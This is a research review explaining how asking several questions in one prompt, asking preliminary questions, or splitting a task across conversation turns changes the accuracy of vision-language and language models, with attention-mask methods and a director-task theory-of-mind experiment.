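Guo, Huang and colleagues tracked individual answers from one arrangement to the other, which neither of these papers did, and their results explain much of the conflict. Besides testing the 22 models on photographs from the DCI dataset, they tested 14 of them on 238 web pages with ten questions each, 300 financial tables with twenty each, and 700 everyday scenes with five each.

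On DCI, every model repaired between 15.4% and 29.8% of its errors when it got all the questions together, with no clear trend by size. Damage rates varied much more, from 30.8% to 4.7%, and were generally lower in more accurate models. Weighting the two rates by the shares of wrong and right answers gives the points of accuracy that each model gained and lost:

| Model | Accuracy alone | Repair rate | Damage rate | Points gained | Points lost | Net change |
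|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 43.9 | 24.8 | 30.8 | 13.9 | 13.5 | +0.4 |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 53.4 | 29.8 | 14.3 | 13.9 | 7.6 | +6.3 |
| Molmo2-O-7B | 60.2 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 9.7 | 13.5 | −3.8 |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.5 | 16.8 | 29.2 | 6.3 | 18.3 | −12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.0 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 5.0 | 9.5 | −4.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.4 | 25.3 | 5.5 | 6.2 | 4.1 | +2.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.8 | 20.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.6 | +1.1 |

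Seven of the 22 models gained accuracy and the other fifteen lost some. The weakest models' accuracy barely changed. A large share of their right answers became wrong, but they had so many wrong answers to correct that the gains roughly offset the losses. Models in the middle lost the most accuracy because they had fewer wrong answers to correct, and many of them still got a large share of their previously right answers wrong. Some of the strongest models gained slightly because so few of their right answers became wrong.

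Accuracy doesn't fully determine the damage rate, though. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about as accurate as InternVL3-8B when the questions are asked separately (65.0%), but its damage rate is only 17.5%.

This explanation fits the earlier results. Most of the models in ROPE were weak by current standards, so heavy damage would explain their losses, and light damage would explain why GPT-4o had none. On receipts, related fields give the model more context, which should raise the repair rate even for a small model. The financial tables offer some support. Gemma-4-12B repaired 35.8% of its errors there and Gemma-4-31B repaired 46.8%, the highest rates in the study. But accuracy on the tables, pooled over all 14 models, was about the same in both arrangements, so asking about related fields in a document doesn't guarantee a gain. Without repair and damage rates from the two older papers, the explanation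 remains an inference.

### Whether the other questions really help

Irrelevant text also turns some wrong answers into right ones, so a repair rate of 20% isn't enough to show that the other questions helped. Guo, Huang and colleagues kept the target image and the target question, and replaced the earlier questions with others of matched length. One set contained arithmetic and word puzzles that involved no image, and another contained real questions written for a different photograph, which the model never saw. Many of these questions had no answer in the displayed image, so every condition in this comparison allowed the model to reply "N/A".

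The table gives repair rates, averaged over the 22 models, by the position of the target question in the list. The last column gives the damage rate.

| Earlier questions | Question 1 | 2–5 | 6–10 | 11–16 | All of 2–16 | Damage, 2–16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same image | 11.1 | 20.3 | 21.8 | 23.9 | 22.3 | 14.4 |
| Text only | 10.0 | 17.3 | 16.1 | 14.5 | 15.7 | 15.6 |
| Other image | 8.3 | 15.7 | 13.2 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 28.3 |

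Arithmetic puzzles repaired 15.7% of the errors, so most of the repair rate does not depend on information about the scene. The remaining 6.6 points are specific to the image. Still, questions about the same image repaired more errors than text-only questions in all 22 models, by 1.4 to 14.1 points, and more than other-image questions in 20. The advantage of same-image questions also grew with the number of earlier questions, while repair in the two control conditions peaked early and then declined.

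Same-image questions also did slightly less damage than the puzzles. About 64% of answers were right at the start, so the two differences together amount to roughly three points of accuracy. Questions about the same photograph therefore led to higher accuracy than other text of the same length, but in most of the models they still lowered accuracy compared with no extra text.

The damage from other-image questions is harder to interpret. A model that has just answered "N/A" to several questions about missing objects may answer "N/A" again when the object is there. That error would count as damage but would be weak evidence of how well the model recognizes objects.

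The researchers tested whether earlier questions help only because some of them ask about the same object. They compared the box around each target with the boxes around earlier targets, and counted two boxes as overlapping if they shared at least a tenth of the total area they covered. When the target overlapped no earlier one, repair still rose from 18.6% at positions 2–5 to 22.5% at positions 11–16. Over all positions after the first, it was 20.9%, compared with 15.0% with text-only questions. In the kitchen photograph from the first section, questions about the cups and the knife could therefore help a model answer one about the stove.

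This seems to conflict with the receipt results, where unrelated fields didn't help. But Loem and Hosaka measured only the net change, and unrelated fields might have improved some answers while making as many others worse.

### How earlier questions direct attention

When an image comes before the questions, the questions can't change how the model encodes it, so any help must come from how the later tokens use that encoding.

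In earlier work on single questions, *What's in the Image?*, Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024) stopped a model's reply tokens from attending to the image. The model could still name the main objects and some of their spatial relations. When they instead stopped the question tokens from attending to the image, the model could no longer give meaningful answers, even though the reply tokens could attend to the image directly. This suggests that while reading a question, the model stores a compressed description of the image in the question's tokens, which later tokens can use.

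Guo, Huang and colleagues looked for a similar effect between questions, using the 14 models for which they could read attention weights and set custom masks. At the last token of each question, before the model had written any answer, they measured how much of the attention to the image fell on the target's box. They divided this by the average for random boxes of the same size, so a ratio of 1 means the target gets no more attention than the average random box. When questions were asked alone, the models' ratios ranged from 1.75 to 4.01.

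Asking the questions together raised the ratio in all 14 models, by between 1% and 55%. For one question about a temple, the target's share of the attention to the image rose from 0.59% to 19.8% on Gemma-4-12B. Text-only questions lowered the ratio in nine models and raised it in the other five, including all four Gemma models. Gemma-4-E2B's ratio rose by 55% after same-image questions and by 36% after text-only ones, so much of the increase in that family is unrelated to the scene.

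The ratio compares parts of the image with one another, so it can rise even if the target gets no more attention in total. In one example, Ministral-3-8B had to say which way a woman in a gymnasium was facing. It answered incorrectly when the question stood alone and correctly when it came with others. With the other questions added, the target's share of the image attention rose from 9.4% to 18.7%, but the image's share of all attention fell from 26.6% to 12.7% because the longer prompt took up the rest. The target therefore received about 2.5% of all attention when the question stood alone and 2.4% when it came with others, while attention to the rest of the image fell.

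### Blocking the earlier questions' view of the image

Attention patterns show only correlation, so the researchers also ran an intervention. For each question after the first, they kept the earlier questions in the prompt but blocked their tokens from attending to the image. The target question could still attend to the image and to the text of the earlier questions. If the earlier questions helped only through their wording, accuracy should have stayed the same. Both with and without the block, the researchers hid the other questions from the model while it generated its answer, so that those questions couldn't interfere at that stage.

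Accuracy fell in all 14 models, by 1.77 points on average. The loss grew from 1.06 points for questions in positions 2–5 to 2.56 points in positions 11–16, as expected if each earlier question adds some information about the scene. Gemma-4-E4B lost only 0.07 points, about one answer. But when the researchers added two more random question orders, all 14 models again lost accuracy, by 1.63 points on average. On web pages, every model lost accuracy, by 2.87 points on average.

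Blocking the earlier questions' access to the picture removed 24.6% of the repaired answers, so about three-quarters of the repairs didn't depend on that access. The wording of the earlier questions may explain some of the remaining repairs, and others are probably chance changes like those seen with arithmetic puzzles.

A language model processes its tokens in a stack of layers, each with its own attention step. To locate the effect, the researchers repeated the block in one window of consecutive layers at a time, each about one-sixth of the stack. In 12 of the 14 models, the block had the most effect in a window centred between 30% and 64% of the way through the stack. In Gemma-4-12B, this window covered layers 16 to 23 of 48. The target question's own focus weakened most in a window that began 3 to 11 layers later, at layer 24 in the same model. This suggests that the model first adds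 information from the image to the tokens of the earlier questions, then uses it to find the current question's target.

Blocking the most sensitive window removed between 13.8% and 33.8% of a sample of repaired answers, but at most 6.3% of answers that were right in both arrangements. The authors take this as a sign that the block removes help from other questions without disturbing perception in general. The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because repaired answers were wrong to begin with and are probably close calls that any disturbance could flip. A better control is blocking the deep layers on the same repaired questions, which removed at most 5.0% of the answers.

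### What the first answer shows

These experiments explain repair. To see where damage comes from, consider the order of the tokens in a single-round prompt:

> V, I, Q₁, …, Q_K, A₁, …, A_K

where V is the image, I the instructions, Q₁ to Q_K the questions and A₁ to A_K the answers. The model reads Q₁ just as it would if the question were alone, but it writes A₁ with all K questions in view. Any effect of the other questions on the first answer must therefore arise during answering.

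The 14 models answered a total of 1,384 first questions. Compared with separate questioning, the single-round prompt damaged 127 answers and repaired 53. When the researchers hid the later questions (Q₂ to Q_K) from the models while they wrote the first answer (A₁), the prompt damaged only 61 answers and repaired 24. So the later questions caused some of the changes in the first answers, and they did more harm than good.

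With the other questions hidden, the model has almost the same information for the first answer as when it gets the question alone. Yet 85 of the 1,384 answers, about 6%, changed between right and wrong. Small differences, such as the line break after the question, and rounding in the calculations probably caused these changes. The rough noise floor for this experiment is therefore 6%, so about half of the 13% of first answers that changed in the ordinary single-round prompt were probably noise.

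### Reading together, answering apart

If other questions help the model while it reads but hurt while it answers, it makes sense to show them only during reading. Guo, Huang and colleagues propose a method that does this with an attention mask and no further training. The model reads the whole prompt as usual, but while it writes the answer to question k, the mask hides all the other questions.

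A mask is a table of numbers that the model adds to its attention scores before turning them into shares. Adding 0 changes nothing, and adding −∞ reduces a token's share to zero. For a token u that is attending and a token v that it might attend to, the mask for answer k is

> Mₖ(u, v) = −∞ if v comes after u,
> or if u is in Aₖ and v is in Qⱼ, for any j ≠ k,
> or if u is in Aᵢ and v is in Qⱼ, for any i < k and j > k;
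>
> Mₖ(u, v) = 0 otherwise.

The first condition is ordinary causal attention. The second hides all other questions from the answer to question k. The third hides questions after k from the earlier answers, because the answer to question k can still attend to those answers and could otherwise get information about the later questions through them. The method also renumbers the answer tokens' positions so that they appear to directly follow question k.

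When the model answers the knife question in the kitchen example, it can attend to the photograph, the instructions, the knife question and its own answer about the cups, but not to the questions about the cups and the stove. However, it read the cup question before the knife question, so any information it took from the cup question remains in the knife question's tokens.

Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering*, use masks for a different purpose. Their method also puts many questions in one prompt, but it hides them from one another during both reading and answering, so that each answer comes out as it would with separate questioning. A token can attend only to earlier tokens of its own question and answer, and to the instructions and source text that it would have if the question stood alone. Its position number is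 also the one it would have in that case. For a question of x tokens after p tokens of instructions and c tokens of source text, answer token t gets position

> p + c + x + (t − 1)

If the instructions take 40 tokens, the passage 300 and the question 12, the first answer token is at position 352, no matter how many other questions the prompt contains.

| While the model handles one question, it can use | Ordinary single-round prompt | Guo, Huang and colleagues | Glavas and colleagues |
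|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier questions, when reading | yes | yes | no |
| Other questions, when answering | yes | no | no |
| Its earlier answers | yes | yes | no |

Glavas and colleagues' method can generate all the answers in parallel, one token of each per step, because the answers don't depend on one another. This saves time because a processor generating text spends much of its time loading stored results from memory, and here it loads the results for the shared passage once for all the questions. On most of their tests, the method answered about two to seven times as many questions per second as ordinary batched processing. Depending on the model and dataset, 91.3% to 100% of the answers matched those from separate prompts word for word, and the researchers attribute the remaining differences to rounding.

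This design better suits an evaluator who wants the results of separate questioning with less computation. The model can't use one question to help answer another, so the design works only if each question can be answered on its own. Glavas and colleagues tested it on language models with text passages, so its speed and accuracy with images are unknown.

### Where the mask helps and where it fails

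Guo, Huang and colleagues compared their mask with the ordinary single-round prompt on all four datasets. The table gives accuracy pooled over the 14 models.

| Images | Questions per prompt | Separate | Single-round | With the mask | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (DCI) | 16 | 62.8 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 12 of 14 |
| Web pages (WebUI) | 10 | 72.6 | 67.3 | 69.6 | 10 of 14 |
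| Financial tables (FinTabNet) | 20 | 46.9 | 46.6 | 46.3 | 8 of 14 |
| Everyday scenes (GQA) | 5 | 64.3 | 64.4 | 64.4 | 5 of 14 |

On the photographs, the mask recovered 70% of what the models lost by getting the questions together. Most of this came from a drop in damaged answers, from 1,901 to 1,625 on questions after the first, while repaired answers rose from 1,408 to 1,494. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained the most, from 59.8% to 64.5%, just short of its 65.0% with separate questions. The average gain of 1.80 points is for one random order of the questions, and two other orders gave 1.28 and 1.30.

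The mask raised scores most on web pages, for models that had done much worse with the single-round prompt. InternVL3-8B fell from 70.4% with separate questions to 44.1% with ten together, and the mask raised it to 55.4%. That is still 15 points below its score with separate questions, so hiding the other questions during answering recovers only part of the loss. The rest may arise while the model reads the prompt, which the mask doesn't affect, or come from the model's own earlier answers, which remain visible.

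Asking five questions together caused no net loss on the everyday scenes, so the mask had little to recover. On the financial tables, the mask lowered the scores of some models. Gemma-4-E2B dropped from 45.3% to 32.8% and Gemma-4-E4B from 56.5% to 54.0%, and the authors don't know why. Without these two models, the average on the tables would have risen by 0.9 points.

On images other than photographs, the most accurate models gained little or nothing from the mask. On the tables, Gemma-4-31B scored 89.2% with separate questions, 91.5% with all twenty together and 90.6% with the mask. On web pages, it and two other strong models, Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-VL-32B, also did slightly better with all the questions together than with separate questions or the mask. Seeing the other questions while answering may help these models slightly. The differences are mostly around a point or less, but they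 go in the same direction as GPT-4o's gain on the seen images in ROPE.

To make sure that only the mask differed, the researchers had the model answer one question at a time and filled in the earlier answers from an ordinary single-round run. In normal use, the model would write those earlier answers under the mask too, and they would sometimes be different, so these scores are a limited guide to the mask's effect in practice.

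### How far these results reach

All 22 models in the main study are open-weight and have 1 to 35 billion parameters. The commercial models in the two older papers, GPT-4V and GPT-4o, date from 2023 and 2024. If damage keeps falling as models improve, the strongest current systems should lose little from a prompt with sixteen questions and might even gain. The trend across the 22 models suggests this, but none of these studies tested it.

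The number of questions probably matters as well. Asking five together did not lower scores on the everyday scenes, while asking sixteen together lowered them by 2.6 points on the photographs, though the two datasets also differ in other ways. *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026) found a similar pattern on text when varying only the number of questions. It put up to 64 unrelated questions into one prompt for three Qwen3 models. Accuracy was stable or slightly lower with fewer than 16 questions per prompt for sorting news stories by topic, and with fewer than 8 for solving school mathematics problems.

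The 22-model study's other main limits are its short answers and lack of reasoning. Reasoning could reduce the damage by letting a model go back to each question and check the image again, but it also puts much more text between the photograph and the later answers. On text problems, reasoning models still do worse when asked several things at once. *REST* (2025) gave 34 of them several problems per prompt from seven benchmarks, and even DeepSeek-R1, which solved 97.0% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark when given them one at a time, did substantially worse. Some models with nearly identical, almost perfect scores on single problems had very different scores when they had to solve several together.

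## Asking an intermediate question first

In the tests so far, each question was scored separately, and none was meant to prepare the model for another. Other evaluations split a single task into a preliminary question and a final one. For example, to test whether a model can tell that the kitchen has enough cups for four guests, an evaluator might first ask it to count the cups. Some evaluators do this to find the cause of a failure, and others hope the first answer will make the second more accurate.

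### A correct report beside a wrong action

Tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people see, know and want, often take this form. *SimpleToM* (2024) uses short stories and asks, in separate questions, whether a character is likely to be aware of a key fact and which of two things the character will do next. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) gave these questions to Llama-3.1-8B in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*. The model got 99.4% of the awareness questions right but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions, well below the 50% that guessing would give.

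The usual conclusion is that the model can work out what the character knows but fails to use it. Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations for this failure. The model may be unable to reason from a belief to an action, or it may be able to but not do so unprompted. Reminding Llama of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, which favours the second explanation for many of the questions. The researchers caution that this improvement doesn't prove the model already had all the knowledge it needed, and that the remaining errors don't prove it lacks the capacity.

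Many tests ask for the report and the action in one prompt. The usual conclusion then also requires that asking for the report does not change the action. If it does, the test itself may have caused the wrong action. Guo, Ren and colleagues checked this by asking for the action both with and without the report.

### The director experiment

The experiment adapts the Director Task from psychology, in which a person moves objects for a director who can't see all of them. If the director asks for "the small candle" but can't see the smallest one, reaching for that one counts as an egocentric error, which adults still make.

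In the adapted version, which uses the pictures of numbered blocks described earlier, the partition hides the largest of three or four blocks from the director. The director says "move the largest block", and the answer key gives the largest block that the director can see. The researchers compared the basic prompt, which first asks which blocks the director can see (the visibility question), with one that omits this question. They sent each prompt five times for each of 160 scenes, for a total of 800 calls per prompt and model.

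The table gives the percentage of replies that chose the hidden block and the percentage that chose the correct one.

| Model | Hidden block, without the question | Hidden block, with it | Correct block, without the question | Correct block, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 2.0 | 13.8 | 92.9 | 79.9 |
| gpt-5.6-sol | 2.0 | 13.8 | 90.6 | 81.0 |
| gpt-6-sol | 6.5 | 52.5 | 91.1 | 46.8 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 3.6 | 91.9 | 90.8 | 6.4 |
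| gpt-5.6-luna | 4.8 | 82.1 | 60.3 | 7.6 |
| gpt-6-luna | 37.3 | 78.3 | 36.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9 | 41.8 | 64.6 | 51.4 |
| grok-4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 86.3 | 87.9 |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8 | 20.4 | 56.0 | 55.8 |

The visibility question raised choices of the hidden block by 12 to 88 percentage points on the six GPT models and by 17 points on Qwen3.8-27B. It had no detectable effect on grok-4.6 or Muse Glimmer-30B. gpt-6-astra, the most capable GPT model in the study, received only the version with the question and chose the hidden block in 2 of 800 replies.

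The six GPT models answered the visibility question correctly in 88% to 97% of replies. In 83% of its replies, gpt-5.6-terra answered it correctly but chose the hidden block. Without the visibility question, the same model chose the correct block 91% of the time. An evaluator who saw only the replies with the question would miss this and conclude that the model can tell what the director sees but almost never acts on it.

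Muse Glimmer-30B made a different kind of error, often misjudging what the director could see. It reported the director's view correctly in only 65% of replies, and in 161 of the 163 cases where it chose the hidden block, it also reported the view incorrectly. The usual reading would identify this failure correctly.

### The same question in a round of its own

The study also compared one round with two directly, by moving the visibility question to its own round before the request. Three GPT models got this version (gpt-5.6-terra, gpt-6-sol and gpt-5.6-luna). Compared with no visibility question, asking it raised their choices of the hidden block by 49 to 88 points in a single round and by 28 to 95 points in two. These ranges imply that the separate round weakened the effect on at least one model and strengthened it on at least one other. Asking a preliminary question in an earlier round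 therefore doesn't stop it from affecting the scored answer.

The visibility question made Qwen3.8-27B choose the hidden block more often in a single round but less often in two. The model reported the director's view about as accurately in both arrangements, so a better understanding of what the director sees can't explain the difference. The model reasons before each reply, so a second round separates its reasoning about the director's view from its reasoning about the move. This separation might be the cause, but the study didn't test it.

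The visibility question also raised choices of the hidden block when it came after the request in the same prompt, by 19 to 63 points on the three GPT models. The question can therefore affect the model's choice even if the model hasn't written its report first. This fits the earlier finding that later questions in a single-round prompt can change the answer to the first.

### What the controls rule out

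A nearby question can change an answer regardless of its content, so the researchers replaced the visibility question with one about the number of blocks on the table. In the five GPT models tested this way, the new question changed how often they chose the hidden block by at most 5.4 points. In Qwen3.8-27B, it lowered that rate by 15.3 points, whereas the visibility question had raised it.

Any mention of the director's view might also have this effect, so one version of the prompt stated which blocks the director could see and asked only for the move. All four models tested chose the hidden block more often with the visibility question than with this statement, by 28 to 87 points. The statement did raise gpt-6-sol's choices of the hidden block by 20.8 points.

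In the most informative control, the final question is which block the director means by "the largest block", rather than which block the model will move. If the visibility question only drew attention to the hidden block, it should cause errors here too. In the three GPT models that got both final questions in the same batch, the visibility question raised choices of the hidden block by at most 3.6 points when the final question was about what the director meant, compared with 49 to 88 points when it was about what the model would move. The models reported the director's view with about equal accuracy in both cases.

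The digits on the blocks don't explain the result either. A model could take "largest" to mean the highest number, but the effect was about as large when the hidden block did not have the highest number.

### How the models read the request

Guo, Ren and colleagues conclude that first asking what the director can see leads models to interpret "which number will you move?" as a question about their own view, in which the hidden block is the largest.

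The most direct evidence comes from the reasoning that Qwen3.8-27B writes before it answers. The model chose the largest block in its own view in 12% of its reasoning texts without the visibility question and in 39% with it. In 318 of the 334 replies that then chose the hidden block, the model had assumed in its reasoning that the director couldn't see that block. Another model, gpt-6-astra, classified these texts. Two people who didn't know the hypotheses also classified a sample of 36; one agreed with gpt-6-astra on all 36 and the other on 34. However, a model's written reasoning doesn't always produce its answer.

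The GPT models' reasoning isn't visible, so the evidence for them comes from changing the question's wording. Asking "Which number does the director want you to move?" made models choose the hidden block 12 to 76 points less often. Asking for the number on the block "that you will move" made four of the six models choose it 4 to 31 points more often. The explanation predicts both changes, since the first wording points to the director's intention and the second to the model's own action.

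Changing the preliminary question from what the director could see to which blocks the director *knows* are on the table also reduced how often gpt-5.6-terra chose the hidden block, from 92.1% of replies to 6.1%. Some models may have assumed that the director knew about the hidden block without seeing it. This can't fully explain the results for gpt-6-sol, gpt-5.6-luna and gpt-6-luna, which still chose the block 36% to 47% of the time even when they reported that the director did not know about it.

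Question order has a similar effect on people in surveys. Guo, Ren and colleagues cite research in which respondents answered a question about their relationship and then one about their life as a whole. When the survey introduced the two questions together, people answered the second as if it excluded their relationship, apparently because they had already covered it. The visibility question may likewise make the next question seem to be about something other than the director's view.

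### What one added sentence fixes

The original prompt explained when the director could see a block, but not what the director knew or which blocks the request could refer to. People sometimes refer to things they can't currently see, so the prompt arguably allowed choosing the hidden block. The researchers therefore added a sentence stating that the director doesn't know about the blocks out of view and so refers only to visible ones.

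With this sentence, fewer than 1% of each model's replies gave a correct report but chose the hidden block. The visibility question also no longer had much effect, changing the rate of choosing the hidden block by −0.9 to +3.0 points on the three models that were given all four combinations. Both parts of the sentence mattered. With only the part about the director's knowledge, gpt-5.6-luna still made the error in 16.3% of replies, and with only the part about what the words refer to, gpt-6-luna made it in 10.9%.

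However, the sentence didn't make the models accurate. With it, gpt-5.6-terra chose the correct block in 70% of replies, compared with 91% when the prompt included neither the sentence nor the visibility question. (These figures come from different batches, but the gap is much larger than this model's variation between batches.) In most of its remaining errors, it chose the visible block with the highest number, a second misreading of "largest" that could then occur more often because the sentence had removed the first.

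### An earlier design with the opposite result

Two months earlier, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, had found that asking about the director's view made models *more* accurate. They gave nine models 12 scenes of coloured blocks labelled A, B and C, three times each. The models were right 12.0% of the time when the prompt contained only the question of which block to move, and 59.3% of the time when it began with the question of which blocks the director could see.

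The models varied widely around the average. The number of scenes with a correct move rose from 0 to 10 out of 12 for both gpt-5.5 and claude-sonnet-4.6, and from 0 to 12 for gemini-3.5-flash. But it stayed at 0 for gpt-5.4 and went from 1 to 2 for claude-opus-4.7, while gemini-3.0-pro got all 12 right both ways.

An evaluator would draw opposite conclusions about the same ability from the two studies. In the earlier study, models asked about the director's view and the action separately reported the view correctly 71.3% of the time but rarely acted on it. This gap between reporting and acting nearly disappeared when one prompt asked for both. In the later study, most GPT models acted correctly when asked only for the move, and a large gap appeared when one prompt asked for both.

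The choice of models can't fully explain this, because gpt-5.5 appears in both studies. Asking the visibility question first raised its number of correct scenes from 0 to 10 in one study and lowered its share of correct replies from 92.9% to 79.9% in the other. The baselines matter, since gpt-5.5 could only improve from 0 and had little room to improve from 92.9%, but this doesn't explain why the baselines were so different.

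Reasoning is a plausible cause of the difference between the studies. Zhang, Sun and colleagues ran their test without written reasoning, while the later study let models reason at a medium setting. Without reasoning, the visibility question may be the model's main opportunity to work out what the director sees, but models that reason may do this anyway. Qwen3.8-27B worked out the director's view in 751 of 800 replies without being asked about it, so adding the question changed little except how the model read the request.

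This explanation is untested, and the two studies also differ in other ways. The earlier study used letters and colours, and the later one used numbers. The director in the earlier study asked for the smallest block as well as the largest, and the prompts were worded differently. Guo, Ren and colleagues say their data don't show which difference matters. Running the same set of scenes with reasoning switched on and off would be a good start.

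### Splitting a question to raise accuracy

Evaluators and developers also use preliminary questions to help a model. Khan, Kumar BG and colleagues (2023) tested this on BLIP-2, an early vision-language model, in *Exploring Question Decomposition for Zero-Shot VQA*. They used about 22,000 questions that need some reasoning, such as whether a banana is ready to eat. People had already written simpler sub-questions for these, such as what colour the banana is. The table shows the accuracy of the smaller of two BLIP-2 models.

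| Added to the prompt | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0 |
| Sub-question with the correct answer | 88.6 |
| The same words in scrambled order | 84.9 |
| Sub-question with the model's own answer | 84.0 |
| Sub-question with no answer | 83.3 |

Adding the model's own answers to the sub-questions improved results by only 0.7 points over the sub-questions alone, and by nothing on the larger model. Much of the benefit therefore came from the sub-questions themselves, which show the model what a person thought was worth checking.

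A model that has to write its own sub-questions doesn't get this help. Khan and colleagues tested this on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about photographs that need outside knowledge. Sub-questions written by the larger BLIP-2 corrected 14.1% of its errors but made 26.4% of its right answers wrong, which lowered its accuracy by about seven percentage points. The smaller BLIP-2 lost about 1.5 points.

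A corrected answer also doesn't show that the sub-question was a good one. On one test, very small language models wrote sub-questions for the larger BLIP-2. Many of the sub-questions were gibberish, but accuracy still rose from 46.5% to as much as 68.6%. *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) looked for questions that a model got wrong when asked directly but right after splitting them up, and treated these as likely to need splitting. Some probably did, but this selection will also include questions whose answers would have flipped with any change to the prompt.

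Training a model to ask itself sub-questions has so far helped little more than training it to answer directly. Amjith (2026), in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B by rewarding correct answers, with or without sub-questions. On A-OKVQA, the model scored 46.8% before training, 51.6% after training on direct answers and 52.2% after training with sub-questions. The difference between the two trained versions is three of the 500 test questions.

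Sub-questions can also lower a model's score when the task is easy. On CLEVR, a set of questions about simple geometric scenes, the model trained with sub-questions on A-OKVQA scored 97.6% when it answered directly and 81.0% when it had to write sub-questions first.

### One reply or two calls

The clearest recent gains come from charts. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) created 1,077 questions that each require comparing, adding or subtracting two values in a chart. In separate calls, they asked five open-weight models with up to about nine billion parameters to read the two values from the chart, to solve the question from the correct values without seeing the chart, and to answer the question directly. In 40.2% to 75.6% of cases where the direct answer was wrong, the model had succeeded at both other tasks. Because the calls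 were separate, this comparison doesn't depend on the premise that failed in the director experiment.

Models were 11.6 to 25.0 points more accurate than with direct answers when they read the chart's values in one call and answered from those values in a second call, without the chart. Asking for the values and the answer in a single reply hardly helped. Qwen3.5-9B scored 65.65% when answering directly, 66.67% when stating the values first in the same reply, and 90.62% with two calls. An evaluator who tried only the single prompt would have wrongly concluded that reading the values first doesn't help.

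Qwen3.5-9B no longer needed two calls after fine-tuning to write the values before the answer. It reached 95.0% in one reply, up from 88.0% after fine-tuning on answers alone. Writing a meaningless placeholder first gave 88.0%, and writing the values after the answer gave 88.5%. The model therefore benefits from having the values available while it answers, and a longer reply alone doesn't help.

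### How a wrong first answer carries forward

A wrong preliminary answer can also lead to a wrong final answer. By a rough estimate from its results with two calls, Qwen3.5-9B misread at least one value on about 128 of the 1,077 questions. About 32 of these still ended in a correct answer, so roughly three-quarters led to a wrong one. A misreading can be harmless because some questions, such as which bar is taller, often have the same answer even when one reading is slightly off.

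This also means that a correct final answer doesn't confirm the steps before it. For models fine-tuned to write the visual facts first, 2.7% to 6.3% of correct answers on the chart questions came with a wrong fact. On a more varied set of tasks, the share was as high as 18.2%. In one example, a model miscounted the objects in one of three groups but still correctly identified the middle-sized group.

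Asking for an intermediate step on every question can therefore lower accuracy. On the original ChartQA benchmark, where many questions need no calculation, Wang, Dong and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B write out its evidence and calculations before each answer. This corrected 131 wrong answers but made 513 right answers wrong, and accuracy fell from 86.68% to 71.40%.

Khan and colleagues and Wang, Dong and colleagues both get better results by using the intermediate step selectively. Khan and colleagues asked a sub-question only when the model had low confidence in its first answer. When the larger BLIP-2 wrote its own sub-questions on A-OKVQA, this turned the seven-point loss into a gain of 1.9 points, although they chose the confidence threshold that worked best on the same data. Wang, Dong and colleagues collected both a direct and a reasoned answer, and trained a small add-on to the model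 to choose between them when they disagreed. On ChartQA, this kept 125 of the 131 corrections, made only 6 right answers wrong, and raised accuracy to 91.44%.

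## Delivering one task in pieces over several rounds

An evaluator can also split a single question into pieces that can't be answered on their own. A user with the kitchen photograph might write "I need to count something", then "it's the cups", then "only the ones on the table". The model can't answer properly before the last message, but it has to reply to each one. The evaluator can also deliver a picture this way, one object at a time.

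### The loss on text tasks

The best-known test of splitting a task across rounds uses only text. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces that together contain the same information as the original. The six tasks include writing programs, querying databases and solving school mathematics problems. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later pieces supply the numbers.

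Fifteen models received each instruction in three forms. The full form is the original text in one prompt. The concatenated form lists all the pieces in one prompt, to test whether the rewording alone lowers performance. The sharded form reveals at most one piece per round. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user and chooses which piece to reveal next.

On average, models kept 95% of their score in the full form when given the concatenated form and 61% when given the sharded form, a relative loss of 39%. That figure comes from the paper's results table; its introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be a relative loss of only 28%. On the four tasks scored as right or wrong, GPT-4o got 93.0% in the full form, 90.9% in the concatenated form and 59.1% in the sharded form. Strong models lost about as much as weak ones. Scores fell in the sharded form even though models could try several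 times, since a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a right answer. In a smaller test with two models, cutting an instruction into two pieces was enough to cause the loss.

### Lost ability or lost reliability

Laban and Hayashi ran every instruction ten times in each form and split the drop in performance into two parts. They call the 90th percentile of the ten scores aptitude, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles unreliability. From the full to the sharded form, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. They conclude that performance dropped mostly because the models became erratic, with little loss of ability.

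This conclusion depends on a lenient definition of aptitude. When answers are either right or wrong, the usual percentile formula gives a question full marks for aptitude even if only two of the ten runs succeed. A model whose chance of success on every question fell from 95% to 50% would lose almost no aptitude, and nearly all of the drop would count as unreliability. The result does show that the models could still solve most of the problems some of the time.

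Setting the temperature to zero for both the model and the simulated user didn't help much. GPT-4o's unreliability was still 29.7 points in the sharded form, compared with 2.8 points with the full instruction. Small differences between runs remain even at temperature zero, and they can grow because one changed word in an early reply can alter the rest of the conversation.

### Answering too soon

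A model that answers early has to guess whatever the user hasn't said yet. On the programming and mathematics tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first tried an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when its first try came in the last fifth. Later replies also tended to build on the earlier guesses. Even the correct programs were 27% longer in sharded conversations than when the model got the full instruction at once.

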